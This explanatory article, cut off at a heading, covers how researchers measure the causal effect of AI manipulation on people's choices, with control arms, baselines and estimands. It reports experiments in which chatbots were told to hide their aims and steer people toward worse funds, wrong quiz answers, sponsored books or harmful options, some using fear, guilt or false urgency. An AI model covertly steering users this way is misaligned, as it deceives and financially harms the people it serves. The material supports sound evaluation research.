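# Measuring how much AI manipulation changes people's choices

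## What an AI's effect on choices means

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system, usually a chatbot, that changes what people believe or choose by bypassing their judgement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, lists influence and manipulation among the risks from malicious use of AI, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

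Researchers usually study an AI's effect on choices by experiment. People talk to an AI that has been instructed to promote one option, called the target choice, and researchers then count how many pick it. In studies of harm, the target choice is usually the worse option. The count overstates the AI's effect because it includes people who would have picked the target choice anyway. The manipulation uplift is the change in target choices that the AI caused. To estimate it, researchers need a control arm, which is a group of people randomly assigned to go without the manipulating AI. The estimate depends on what the control arm gets instead (nothing, a leaflet or a human adviser), so an uplift figure means little without that information.

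### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the work behind the manipulation results Google published with its Gemini 3 model, uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour, including manipulation. Rational persuasion uses facts, reasons and evidence, is open about its goals, and succeeds only if the argument holds up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is treated as a type of manipulation, while coercion, which removes options, and nudging, which changes how options are presented, are separate categories.

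*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) puts more weight on concealment. In its account, manipulation involves covertly pursuing an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect, while a persuader argues openly for a position. The two accounts agree on most cases, but they can classify a chatbot differently if it makes only true statements while hiding whose interests it serves. The chatbot fails the test for rational persuasion because its goal is hidden, but it is less clear that it undermines anyone's reasoning.

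Both definitions concern the means of influence. An outcome measure, such as the share of people who picked the target choice, shows how many people changed their minds but not how they were influenced. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure process and outcome separately. They count how often a model uses manipulative cues, as a proxy for harm in the process itself, and measure changes in beliefs and behaviour, as a proxy for harmful outcomes. They call the outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative" because both fair arguments and manipulative cues may have contributed to the changes. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often people changed their minds.

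Other evaluations do not distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", whatever arguments produced it. The resulting percentage measures influence, and showing that the influence was manipulation requires further evidence from the instructions given to the model or from the transcripts.

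### Two choices, only one of them visible

Suppose a woman has to choose between two savings products, and a chatbot may or may not advise her first. Statisticians describe her choice with two numbers, called potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if she would make the target choice after talking to the chatbot, and 0 if she would not. Y(0) is defined the same way for her choice without the chatbot. The AI's effect on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If she would make the target choice either way, the difference is zero.

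No one can observe both the choice a person makes after talking to a chatbot and the choice she would have made without it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) applies this framework to viewers of Fox News, a Republican-leaning American television channel. A researcher can learn that a viewer voted Republican, but not how the same viewer would have voted without watching. Some viewers would have voted Republican anyway, so the broadcasts did not change their votes. Asking people for their choice before and after a conversation with a chatbot only partly solves this problem, because people also change their minds when they reconsider a choice without AI.

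European law contains the same implicit comparison. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour, so that people take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The European Union amended Article 5 in July 2026 to add bans on certain sexual imagery, but left this wording unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a changed decision is not enough for the prohibition to apply. There must also be a manipulative or deceptive technique, an appreciable loss of the ability to decide in an informed way, and actual or likely significant harm. An experiment that counts choices can provide evidence that decisions changed, but it doesn't establish whether the technique was manipulative or deceptive.

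### Four types of person

Each person has two potential outcomes, each either 1 or 0, so there are four possible kinds of people. The terms in the last column come from *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024).

| Type | Choice without the AI | Choice with the AI | Economists' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the target choice | target | target | already-persuaded |
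| Never makes it | other | other | never-persuadable |
| Moved towards it | other | target | treatment-persuadable |
| Moved away from it | target | other | treatment-contrarian |

Jun and Lee give a reason to expect some people to move away from the target: a message can cause distrust or annoyance, and one that is too manipulative may produce resistance. For example, a customer who was about to buy the worse product by accident might notice the sales pitch and buy the other one.

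Random assignment solves part of the problem. If chance decides who meets the AI, each of the four types should turn up in roughly equal proportions in both groups. Let p0 be the share of the control arm that makes the target choice and p1 the share of the AI group that does. Then:

- p0 = (always) + (moved away)
- p1 = (always) + (moved towards)

The four shares must also add up to 100%. That makes three equations for four unknowns, and many different populations fit the same pair of rates. Here are two invented ones:

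| Type | Few strong reactions | Many strong reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 40% | 10% |
| Never | 40% | 10% |
| Moved towards | 20% | 50% |
| Moved away | 0% | 30% |
| **p0** | **40%** | **40%** |
| **p1** | **60%** | **60%** |

The AI changed the choices of 20 in every 100 people in the left-hand population and 80 in every 100 in the right-hand one. A perfectly run experiment would produce identical results in both populations.

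A larger sample does not help, because the obstacle is not chance error. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website test in which half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected no one, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and vice versa. Kallus proves that the share of people harmed by a change generally cannot be determined exactly, even with unlimited data. The exceptions are cases in which, among people with the same recorded characteristics, everyone in one of the two groups makes the same choice. A study of harm can come close to this when people very rarely make the mistake without the AI. If p0 were exactly zero, the "always" and "moved away" rows would be empty, and the AI would have moved everyone who made the target choice after interacting with it.

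When researchers cannot determine the exact share of people whom the AI moves away from the target choice, they can calculate a range for it. That share cannot exceed p0, the share who make the target choice unaided, or 1 − p1, the share who avoid it after interacting with the AI. Kallus shows that information on participants, such as age or past behaviour, can narrow such ranges, because the same reasoning applies within each group of similar people.

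The alternative is to assume that nobody moves away from the target, which Jun and Lee call the "no backlash" condition. This sets the share who moved away to zero, the "always" share to p0, and the "never" share to 1 − p1. Everyone else moved towards the target. The usual formula for the persuasion rate, the share of people still open to persuasion whom the AI won over, depends on this assumption. Researchers could reject it if p1 were clearly below p0, but they cannot confirm it from the two rates, because substantial backlash can occur even when p1 is above p0, as the invented populations show. The assumption is weakest when manipulation is crude enough for people to notice.

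### An experiment with two index funds

In one online experiment, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, 2026) had participants on the recruitment platform Prolific set up a small savings plan and choose between two index funds. Participants received a fixed fee plus the final value of their plan in real money.

The funds tracked the same fictitious index and differed only in their fees. Each participant first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into a fund in each of six periods, and only then saw the charges. Provider A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from every payment and 3% of the final value. A is better for someone who invests up to 66 units per period, and B is better from 67 units. Before any movement in the index, someone who invests 50 units per period keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.68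 of each payment with A and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.68 with B. For someone who invests 100, the figures are 89.18 and 91.18. The index multiplies both results by the same factor, so its movements don't change which fund is better.

This design makes it clear whether the AI's advice was bad for the person who followed it, which is uncertain in many studies of influence. One fund always pays less, and nobody has a reason of taste or caution to prefer it. The choice is still hard enough for people to get it wrong, because each provider looks cheaper on one of the two fees.

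The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI. The researchers gave it the participant's investment amount and both sets of fees, and randomly chose which provider it should promote. They told it to "subtly steer" participants to that provider if they asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, and never to mention that it was promoting one. They gave it no ready-made arguments. Participants did not know about these instructions. They had to send at least one message, and most commonly sent just one. In a separate check with a neutral request, the model identified the better fund for 99% of 1,000 randomly drawn amounts, so its own mistakes can explain little of the study's results.

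Three hundred participants chose with no advice. About 300 talked to a chatbot that promoted the worse fund, and about 300 to one that promoted the better fund. Another 600 chatted with a human adviser, who was a participant without professional training. The adviser earned £2.50 if the investor picked the provider the adviser had been randomly assigned to promote.

| Advice | Fund promoted | Chose the better fund | Chose the worse fund |
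|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.7% | 36.3% |
| Chatbot | worse | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| Human adviser | worse | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Chatbot | better | 87.2% | 12.8% |
| Human adviser | better | 80.1% | 19.9% |

The chatbot in the table had a neutral label. In another version, the researchers presented it as a service of the participant's bank and disclosed that the bank might profit from the choice. The results barely changed. Participants chose the better fund 35.2% of the time when the chatbot promoted the worse one, and 90.0% when it promoted the better one. In a smaller trial with 200 investors, the advice came from people who reported working as financial advisers. Their clients chose the better fund 38.4% and 82.2% of the time in the same two conditions, results that fall between those for the lay advisers and the AI.

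By the definition in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the chatbot's concealed objective is strong evidence that this was manipulation. The transcripts look less sinister. The chatbot mentioned the providers' fees in 90.8% of its conversations, as an honest adviser would, although a true remark about one fee can mislead if it leaves out the other. The chatbot had the same instruction to steer people and hide the steering whether it was promoting the better fund or the worse one, and when it promoted the better one, its covert influence left many people richer. The table shows what people chose, but readers need the prompt and the transcripts to judge how the chatbot influenced those choices.

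### Baseline error rate and estimand

The baseline error rate, which is p0 in a study of harm, is the share of people in the control arm who make the harmful target choice. Here, 36.3% of people who received no advice chose the worse fund. Among people who used the chatbot that promoted that fund, the share, p1, was 65.6%. The baseline depends on the task and the participants. Different fees would have changed it, and even within this experiment it varied widely with the amount people invested.

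For the chatbot that promoted the better fund, the target choice is that fund and the baseline is 63.7%. Both baselines come from the same 300 unadvised people, and readers need to know which option the AI promoted to interpret the numbers.

An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. It specifies the effect, the people and the comparison. One estimand in the fund experiment is how much a chat with GPT-5 mini, instructed to promote the worse fund, changes the share of people who choose that fund compared with no advice, among Prolific users who passed the comprehension questions. Comparing the chatbot with a human adviser who has the same aim would change the estimand and the answer. The estimate can also differ from the estimand for practical reasons. For example, Greubel and colleagues ran their conditions one after another, so they randomized which fund the chatbot promoted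 but did not strictly randomize who got a chatbot.

Two studies with the same p0 and p1 may still have different estimands. One might estimate what share of the people who would have chosen well without the AI chose badly because of it. The other might estimate what share of the people who chose badly after talking to the AI would have chosen well without it. The answers generally differ because they describe different groups. The wording of Article 5(1)(a) is closer to the second question, because a court would begin with a decision that someone has already made. Jun and Lee point out that this backward-looking quantity, called the probability of necessity in other fields, is useful for establishing causation in legal settings. The first, forward-looking question suits a developer who wants to know how dangerous a chatbot would be to people who now choose well.

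## Raw success rates and the mistakes people make unaided

The raw success rate, p1, is the share of people who make the target choice after meeting the manipulating AI, including those who would have made it anyway. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, 65.6% of people chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it, compared with 36.3% of those who got no advice, so the manipulation uplift was about 29 percentage points. If the chatbot deterred nobody from choosing the worse fund, more than half of those who chose it would have done so unaided.

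The raw rate can also put two results in the wrong order. The chatbot had a larger effect when it promoted the worse fund, which 65.6% of participants then chose, than when it promoted the better fund, which 87.2% chose. This is because 63.7% of people choose the better fund without advice, so the chatbot added only about 24 points.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The same problem appears in larger experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They ran nine experiments with the Gemini 3 Pro model, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. There were 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

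Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions. Under "explicit steering", the model had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under "non-explicit steering", it had a hidden goal but no instruction to use those cues, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the policy experiments, a second language model rated the transcripts and flagged a manipulative cue in 30.3% of the first model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

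The control group read cards with short written arguments instead of talking to an AI, and the cards were as one-sided as the model. The uplift in this study is therefore the extra effect of a conversation over one-sided reading material, which may not be the comparison a reader expects.

Afterwards everyone gave a final opinion and faced two tests of whether they would act on it:

- **Public policy.** Participants considered a national issue, such as police use of live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group.
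- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the United States) between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their plan.
- **Health.** They compared two food supplements, one stronger but with more risk of side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up bonus money for a trial supply.

The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious.

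One of the main outcomes was "strengthened belief". It covers people who started out neutral or already leaning towards the side that the model or the cards promoted, and it records whether they moved clearly further that way. These are the results for explicit steering:

| Subject | Strengthened after AI | Strengthened after cards | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 333 of 567 (58.7%) | 315 of 546 (57.7%) | 1.0 | 1.04 |
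| Public policy | 371 of 660 (56.2%) | 312 of 666 (46.8%) | 9.4 | 1.46 |
| Finance | 316 of 644 (49.1%) | 99 of 588 (16.8%) | 32.2 | 4.76 |

By raw success rate, the AI did best in health and worst in finance. Comparing those rates with the control arm reverses the order, whether the comparison uses the simple difference or the odds ratio (the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other, which equals 1 when there is no difference). Google DeepMind based its public conclusion on this comparison. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the AI as "least effective" on health topics.

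A fairly high raw rate can even hide a negative effect. Under non-explicit steering, 50% of the health group (300 of 600) strengthened their belief after talking to the model, significantly less than the 57.7% who did so after reading the cards. In finance the raw rate was lower, at 41.7%, but it was 25 percentage points higher than the rate for the cards.

Akbulut and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results in health. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' views in finance or the search results in public policy. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health. An uplift near zero can mean that the model persuaded poorly, that the cards it was compared with persuaded well, or both.

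The raw rate can rank domains correctly, though only a control arm can confirm it. Among people who began on the opposite side from the non-explicitly steered model, 62.3% changed sides in finance, 45.7% in public policy and 40.7% in health. In the control arm, which used the cards, the rates were 35.2%, 31.5% and 46.3%, so finance still ranks first and health last after the comparison.

### What counts as a success

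A success rate also depends on how success is defined. In this study, an opinion counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale it already leaned toward. Someone who supported a policy at 60 had to reach 80, while someone at 90 only had to reach 95. An opinion counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint in the direction of the model or the cards. A move from 5 to 49 therefore did not count, but a much smaller move from 49 to 51 did.

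The rule for flips also varied slightly between subjects. In health, participants only had to reach 50, but in public policy they had to pass it. Someone who moved from 40 to 50 would therefore count as a success in health and a failure in public policy. The researchers applied the same rule to both arms within each subject, so the comparison with the cards is still fair within a subject. Raw rates are harder to compare across subjects, even before considering the baselines.

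The behavioural outcomes have a more serious problem. The petition in the policy experiments always matched the participant's own final opinion. If the model had urged someone to support facial recognition and she still opposed it, she saw a petition against it. Yet the paper's overview of its measures describes the outcome as signing a petition aligned with the model's goal. If the count includes every signature, some of the recorded successes are people who resisted the model. About 40% of the explicitly steered group signed, compared with 34% of the card group.

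In finance, the monetary outcome also counts people who ignored the model. It records whether participants staked their extra bonus on the investment plan they had settled on, whichever fund it favoured. After explicit steering 62.3% did so, compared with 52.1% after the cards. The conversation made people readier to put money behind their decision, but the outcome does not measure how many had decided as the model wanted. A control arm accounts for people who would have staked the bonus anyway, but it does not separate those who followed the model from those who staked the bonus on a different plan.

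### Change before and after a conversation

A study that records opinions before and after a conversation still needs a control arm, because people also change their answers without any AI. They may think the question over, guess what the researcher wants to hear, or answer a little differently the second time.

The last of these produces regression to the mean. *Regression toward the mean* (Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke, 2008) explains that people with an extreme first measurement tend to be closer to the average at the next one, and that a study without a control group is likely to mistake this for an effect of treatment. Suppose everyone's lasting opinion is 50, but each answer comes out 10 points too high or too low at random. A researcher selects the people who first answered 60 and has a chatbot argue for the other side. Even if the chatbot has no influence, half of them will answer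 40 the second time, and the researcher will record a flip rate of 50%.

Selecting people by their first answer can distort results in either direction, because answers tend to drift towards the middle. This drift adds flips that the AI didn't cause among people who started on the opposing side, and hides some real strengthening of views among people who already leaned the AI's way. The Google DeepMind study selected its card groups in the same way as its AI groups, so comparing them removes the drift that would have happened anyway.

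This kind of drift is familiar in medicine. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, note that control groups in trials of brief alcohol counselling commonly report drinking less by the end. Being asked about drinking may make people cut down. To see whether regression to the mean also contributes, the researchers followed 967 people in New Zealand for six months outside any trial. People with higher initial scores on a drinking questionnaire tended to show larger falls. Without a control group, researchers could have attributed such a fall to a counselling programme.

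The problem can be hard to rule out even with a control condition, as a recent chatbot experiment shows. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to shift the rating and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

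Ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 where the chatbot urged leniency, and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it urged strictness. Two weeks later the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. The chatbot was meant to move ratings towards the middle from both ends, but regression to the mean would do the same. The average rating in the control condition hardly changed, but this does not rule out regression to the mean, because the control scenarios included both high and low first ratings, and falls among the high ones could cancel rises among the low ones. The fair comparison is with control scenarios that started equally high or equally low. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that they say exclude regression to the mean. Randomly assigning which way the chatbot argued would have removed most of the doubt.

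In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group talked to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Any change that comes merely from taking part and talking to an AI should show up in that group too.

*Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data*, a guide to medical research methods, recommends before-and-after studies when an unexposed group is impossible or when the aim is to generate hypotheses. An AI company that notices users changing their minds after conversations with its AI has a reason to run an experiment, but not yet an estimate of the AI's effect.

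### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

A quiz makes it easy to count the mistakes people make unaided. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 Americans ten questions with two possible answers each. One question was whether the longest river in South America is the Amazon or the Oiticica, which does not exist. Others concerned general knowledge or events two weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned 180 people to take the quiz alone, 354 to chat with a human persuader and 354 to chat with Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, they also randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned bonuses.

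The study's headline measure is the "compliance rate", the share of answers that matched the persuader's aim. It is a raw success rate. When the aim was a wrong answer, Claude achieved 45.7% and the human persuaders 35.4%, which makes Claude look about 1.3 times as effective. But people who took the quiz alone got 29.8% of answers wrong. The next table sets the errors against that baseline, and adds a follow-up study with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model:

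| Persuader arguing for the wrong answer | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when alone | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 37.6% | 29.8% | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.9% | 29.8% | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 42.2% | 24.7% | 17.5 |

Claude's effect was nearly twice that of the human persuaders. The large block of unaided mistakes in both compliance rates had made the two look more alike. (Compliance and errors differ slightly because Liu and colleagues scored compliance on the forecasting questions against the recent trend and accuracy against what eventually happened.)

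DeepSeek has a lower raw error rate than Claude but a larger difference from its control arm. The larger difference does not establish that DeepSeek was better at deceiving people, because the follow-up recruited different participants and replaced the forecasting questions with questions on finance and conspiracy theories, which changed both the task and the baseline.

In one robustness check, Liu and colleagues removed 12 questions that more than 90% of the people working alone had answered correctly. Compliance with Claude's wrong answers rose from 45.7% to 50.2%, while the damage to accuracy shrank from 15.1 points to 10.9. Almost nobody working alone gets very easy questions wrong, so Claude caused nearly all the errors that people made on them under persuasion. Without those questions, people made mistakes at a higher rate, but Claude caused fewer of them. Researchers can therefore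 get a higher raw success rate by choosing harder questions, even with the same persuader.

### Sponsored books

Shopping choices have no correct answer, so unaided choices are harder to classify. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) solved this by choosing at random which products to promote. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick one book from a real catalogue, and secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Whatever their tastes, readers who ignore the promotion have a one-in-five chance of choosing a sponsored book, so the baseline is 20%.

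| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% |

Salvi and colleagues call these percentages the "Persuasion Rate", but they are raw success rates, not the persuasion rate that economists use.

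Comparing the 61.2% rate with different baselines gives at least three estimates of the chatbot's effect. The rate is 41 percentage points above chance, 39 above the search engine and 34 above the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first. The 34-point difference isolates the effect of the instruction to persuade, because everything else about the shop stayed the same. The 39-point difference estimates the effect of replacing a shop's search box with a persuasive chatbot.

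None of the three is a measure of harm, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the rest. When the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of their book, those who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept the book about as often as the others. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group.

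Random targets can replace a control arm in two-option studies as well. Someone who ignores the persuader will agree with a randomly chosen target half the time, however good or bad their own judgement is. In the quiz, overall compliance was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders, which is 17.5 and 9.9 points above 50%. In the fund experiment, the two raw success rates average 76.4%, and the excess over 50% equals the average of the two uplifts. This method gives only the average uplift. To measure how much the chatbot increased mistakes, researchers still need to know how many people choose badly on their own.

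### Uses of the raw rate

Some questions concern total harm, whatever its cause. If 1,000 customers behaved like the participants in the fund experiment, about 656 would end up in the worse fund after talking to the chatbot that promoted it. A bank compensating everyone in that fund would need to budget for all 656. A court asking how many extra customers ended up in the fund because of the chatbot would need the net figure, about 293.

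The raw rate is also an upper limit on the share of people the AI moved to the target choice. If only 2% of users send money to a fraudster after a conversation, the AI persuaded at most 2% of users to do so.

Raw rates are enough to estimate the difference between two persuaders' effects if people are randomly assigned to a persuader and the task is the same. Both groups then have the same expected baseline, and subtracting one rate from the other cancels it. Claude's deceptive compliance rate was 10.3 points higher than the human persuaders', so that difference is a sound estimate of the gap between their effects. The ratio of the two rates is not a ratio of effects, because each rate still includes the baseline.

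This reasoning fails when people aren't assigned to groups at random. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares the success of human and AI persuaders. The AI group had 141 people, but the researchers had initially assigned 66 of them to a human and moved them only because no partner turned up within three minutes. If people who log on at quiet times differ from the rest in how often they err unaided, part of any gap in success rates comes from that difference rather than from the persuaders.

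## Choosing the comparison: no AI, a helpful AI, static text or a human

The same chatbot can have a different manipulation uplift depending on what the control group does. Researchers have compared persuasive chatbots with control groups that received no advice, chatted about something else, talked to an honest chatbot, read written arguments or talked to a human persuader.

The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues shows how wide the range can be. After talking to the chatbot that promoted the worse fund, 65.6% of people chose that fund. Four of the other groups could serve as the control arm:

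| Control arm | Chose the worse fund | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human adviser promoting the worse fund | 51.2% | 14.4 |
| No advice | 36.3% | 29.3 |
| Human adviser promoting the better fund | 19.9% | 45.7 |
| Chatbot promoting the better fund | 12.8% | 52.8 |

Suppose a bank's customers behave like these participants. If they used to decide alone and the bank gives them a chatbot that promotes the worse fund, about 29 more in every 100 will choose that fund. If they already had a chatbot that promoted the better fund and the bank secretly reverses its instructions, about 53 more in every 100 will. If the chatbot replaces human advisers who were already promoting the worse fund for a commission, about 14 more in every 100 will.

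The largest figure contains the no-advice figure:

52.8 = (65.6 − 36.3) + (36.3 − 12.8) = 29.3 + 23.5

The 29.3 points are mistakes that people would not have made alone. The other 23.5 points are help withheld: mistakes that people do make alone, and that a chatbot working in their favour would have prevented. (Greubel and colleagues give this second effect as 23.6 points, because they calculated it before rounding.)

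Whether withheld help counts as harm depends on what help the person could expect. Someone who has paid for advice loses the full 52.8 points when the adviser secretly works for the other side. Blaming a chatbot for all 52.8 points is harder to justify if its user would otherwise have had no advice. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does not make clear whether the comparison is with deciding alone or with having an honest assistant's help.

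Real users differ in what they would have done without the manipulative AI. If half would have decided alone and half would have used the chatbot that promoted the better fund, the uplift for the whole group is the average of 29.3 and 52.8, or about 41 points. Readers can make this conversion whenever a study reports the error rate in every arm, because switching from one control arm to another changes the uplift by the difference between those two arms' error rates.

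### No advice

A no-advice arm shows what people would have chosen alone. It is the right comparison for deciding whether a chatbot leaves people worse off than if they had never used it, and the baseline doesn't depend on how good another adviser is.

If the control group has no AI, the two groups differ in more than manipulation. People who talk to a chatbot also spend longer on the task, read more about it and have more chances to get bored. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants could consult Google's Gemini Flash model while answering questions and others had to. The control group, which had no AI, took a median of about six minutes, and 94% finished while paying attention. Among people who had to message the model before each answer, the median was nearly ten minutes and 70% finished attentively.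 If the people who gave up were the careless ones, the remaining participants would make fewer mistakes for reasons unrelated to the AI's answers.

A comparison with a no-advice arm also can't separate manipulation from incompetence, because a chatbot that sincerely recommends the wrong product will increase mistakes too. This matters little in the fund experiment, where the model could nearly always identify the better fund when asked neutrally, but it could matter a lot with medical or legal questions.

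### An unrelated conversation

Researchers can control for some of these differences by giving the control group a placebo conversation with an AI on an unrelated topic. Both groups then spend time typing to a chatbot and know they are in a study about AI. The comparison then measures the effect of what the AI said about the choice. The study of AI and expert human persuaders mentioned earlier used this kind of control.

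A placebo matters most when the expected effect is small. If chatting alone made people more careless and raised the error rate by two percentage points, that would be a small part of a 29-point uplift but most of a 3-point one.

The drawback of a placebo conversation is that few people chat about an unrelated topic before choosing a savings product, so the result does not describe a change real users would experience. A tiring conversation could also distract people from the task and raise the baseline error rate, which would make the manipulating AI look less harmful than it is.

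### A neutral or helpful AI

In a third design, the control group discusses the same choice with an AI that has no hidden goal. Ideally, both groups use the same model with the same information, so that only the instruction to manipulate differs. Errors from gaps in the model's knowledge then affect both groups, and the uplift measures how people's choices differ between a manipulative AI and an honest one.

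*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 233 participants and OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half considered three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest considered three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. For an emotional problem, they were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

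The participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to an AI for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the AI:

- The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help that served the user.
- The manipulative agent had a hidden target, which was one of the harmful options. Its instructions promised 100 points for steering the user to the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one.
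- The strategy-equipped agent had the same goal and also a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

Nobody made the choices without an AI. The neutral agent is therefore the only control arm, and people's opinions of the good option rose after they talked to it. The table gives the change in average ratings:

| Option rated | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-equipped |
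|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: good option | +1.00 | −0.60 | −1.34 |
| Purchases: hidden target | +0.21 | +1.50 | +1.66 |
| Emotional problems: good option | +1.03 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Emotional problems: hidden target | −0.29 | +1.44 | +0.62 |

For emotional problems, the change in the good option's rating was 1.20 points lower with the manipulative agent than with the neutral one. Only 0.17 points of this difference came from a fall in the manipulated group, and the other 1.03 came from a rise in the neutral group. The manipulative agent mostly talked up the bad option, whose rating rose by 1.44 points, and hardly talked people out of the good one. For purchases, it talked up the bad option and also talked people out of the good one.

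The rise of about one point may be the benefit of honest AI advice, by analogy with the 23.5 points in the fund experiment, but this is only a plausible guess because no group rated the options twice without AI. People who think about a problem for ten turns may come to like the sensible option more, whoever they are talking to.

People's choices also changed in both directions after they talked to the neutral agent. Sabour and colleagues treated each person's highest-rated option as their choice. For purchases, 31.7% of choices improved after the conversation, but 28.3% shifted to a harmful option. For emotional problems, the figures were 28.2% and 12.8%. Some of the harmful shifts were from one bad option to another, so they did not necessarily leave the person worse off. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the model may have influenced this group even without a hidden goal.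 If the neutral agent nudged some people towards bad products, comparing the manipulative agent with it understates the manipulative agent's harm.

With the manipulative agent, harmful shifts occurred in 61.4% of purchase decisions and 42.3% of emotional ones, which is 33.1 and 29.5 percentage points more than with the neutral agent. Giving the agent tactics did not increase harmful shifts further; the strategy-equipped agent's rates were 59.6% and 41.5%.

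Readers may see other figures for this study because its results changed between versions. In the first version, which Sabour and colleagues released in February 2025, the abstract reports harmful shifts in purchases of 62.3% with the manipulative agent and 35.8% with the neutral one, but the body reports 61.4% and 28.3%. Most of the discrepancy is in the figure for the neutral agent, and the uplift is 26.5 points using the abstract's figures and 33.1 using the body's. The body's figures are more credible because, for each agent, they add up to 100% with the other categories of decision.

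The abstract of the third version, from December 2025, reports odds ratios, while the first version's reported shares. The outcome also changed, and is now whether someone rated the hidden target above the good option. This is closer to the agent's goal than a count that includes any switch between harmful options. Because the outcomes differ, the odds ratios in the third version can't be checked against the shares in the first. The third version also calls the findings preliminary. The ratings and shares used here come from the earlier versions.

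Large effects are common with this kind of control, partly because they include the loss of the AI's help. *The Illusion of Choice* compares neutral and manipulated versions of an AI system that retrieves documents to support a decision. Manipulation reduced people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. This is better compared with the fund experiment's 52.8 points than with its 29.3, which would wrongly suggest that the document system was more dangerous. Even the 52.8 is only a loose match, because the chatbot promoting the better fund was also instructed to steer people covertly. An honest chatbot might have left more or fewer people in the worse fund than that chatbot's 12.8%.

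A helpful control also becomes harder to match as AI improves. Suppose a better model cut the share choosing the worse fund from 12.8% to 5% when it promoted the better fund, while 65.6% still chose the worse fund with its manipulative version. The uplift would rise from 52.8 to 60.6 points, even though no more people chose the worse fund. An older model is an awkward reference point for the same reason.

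### One-sided text

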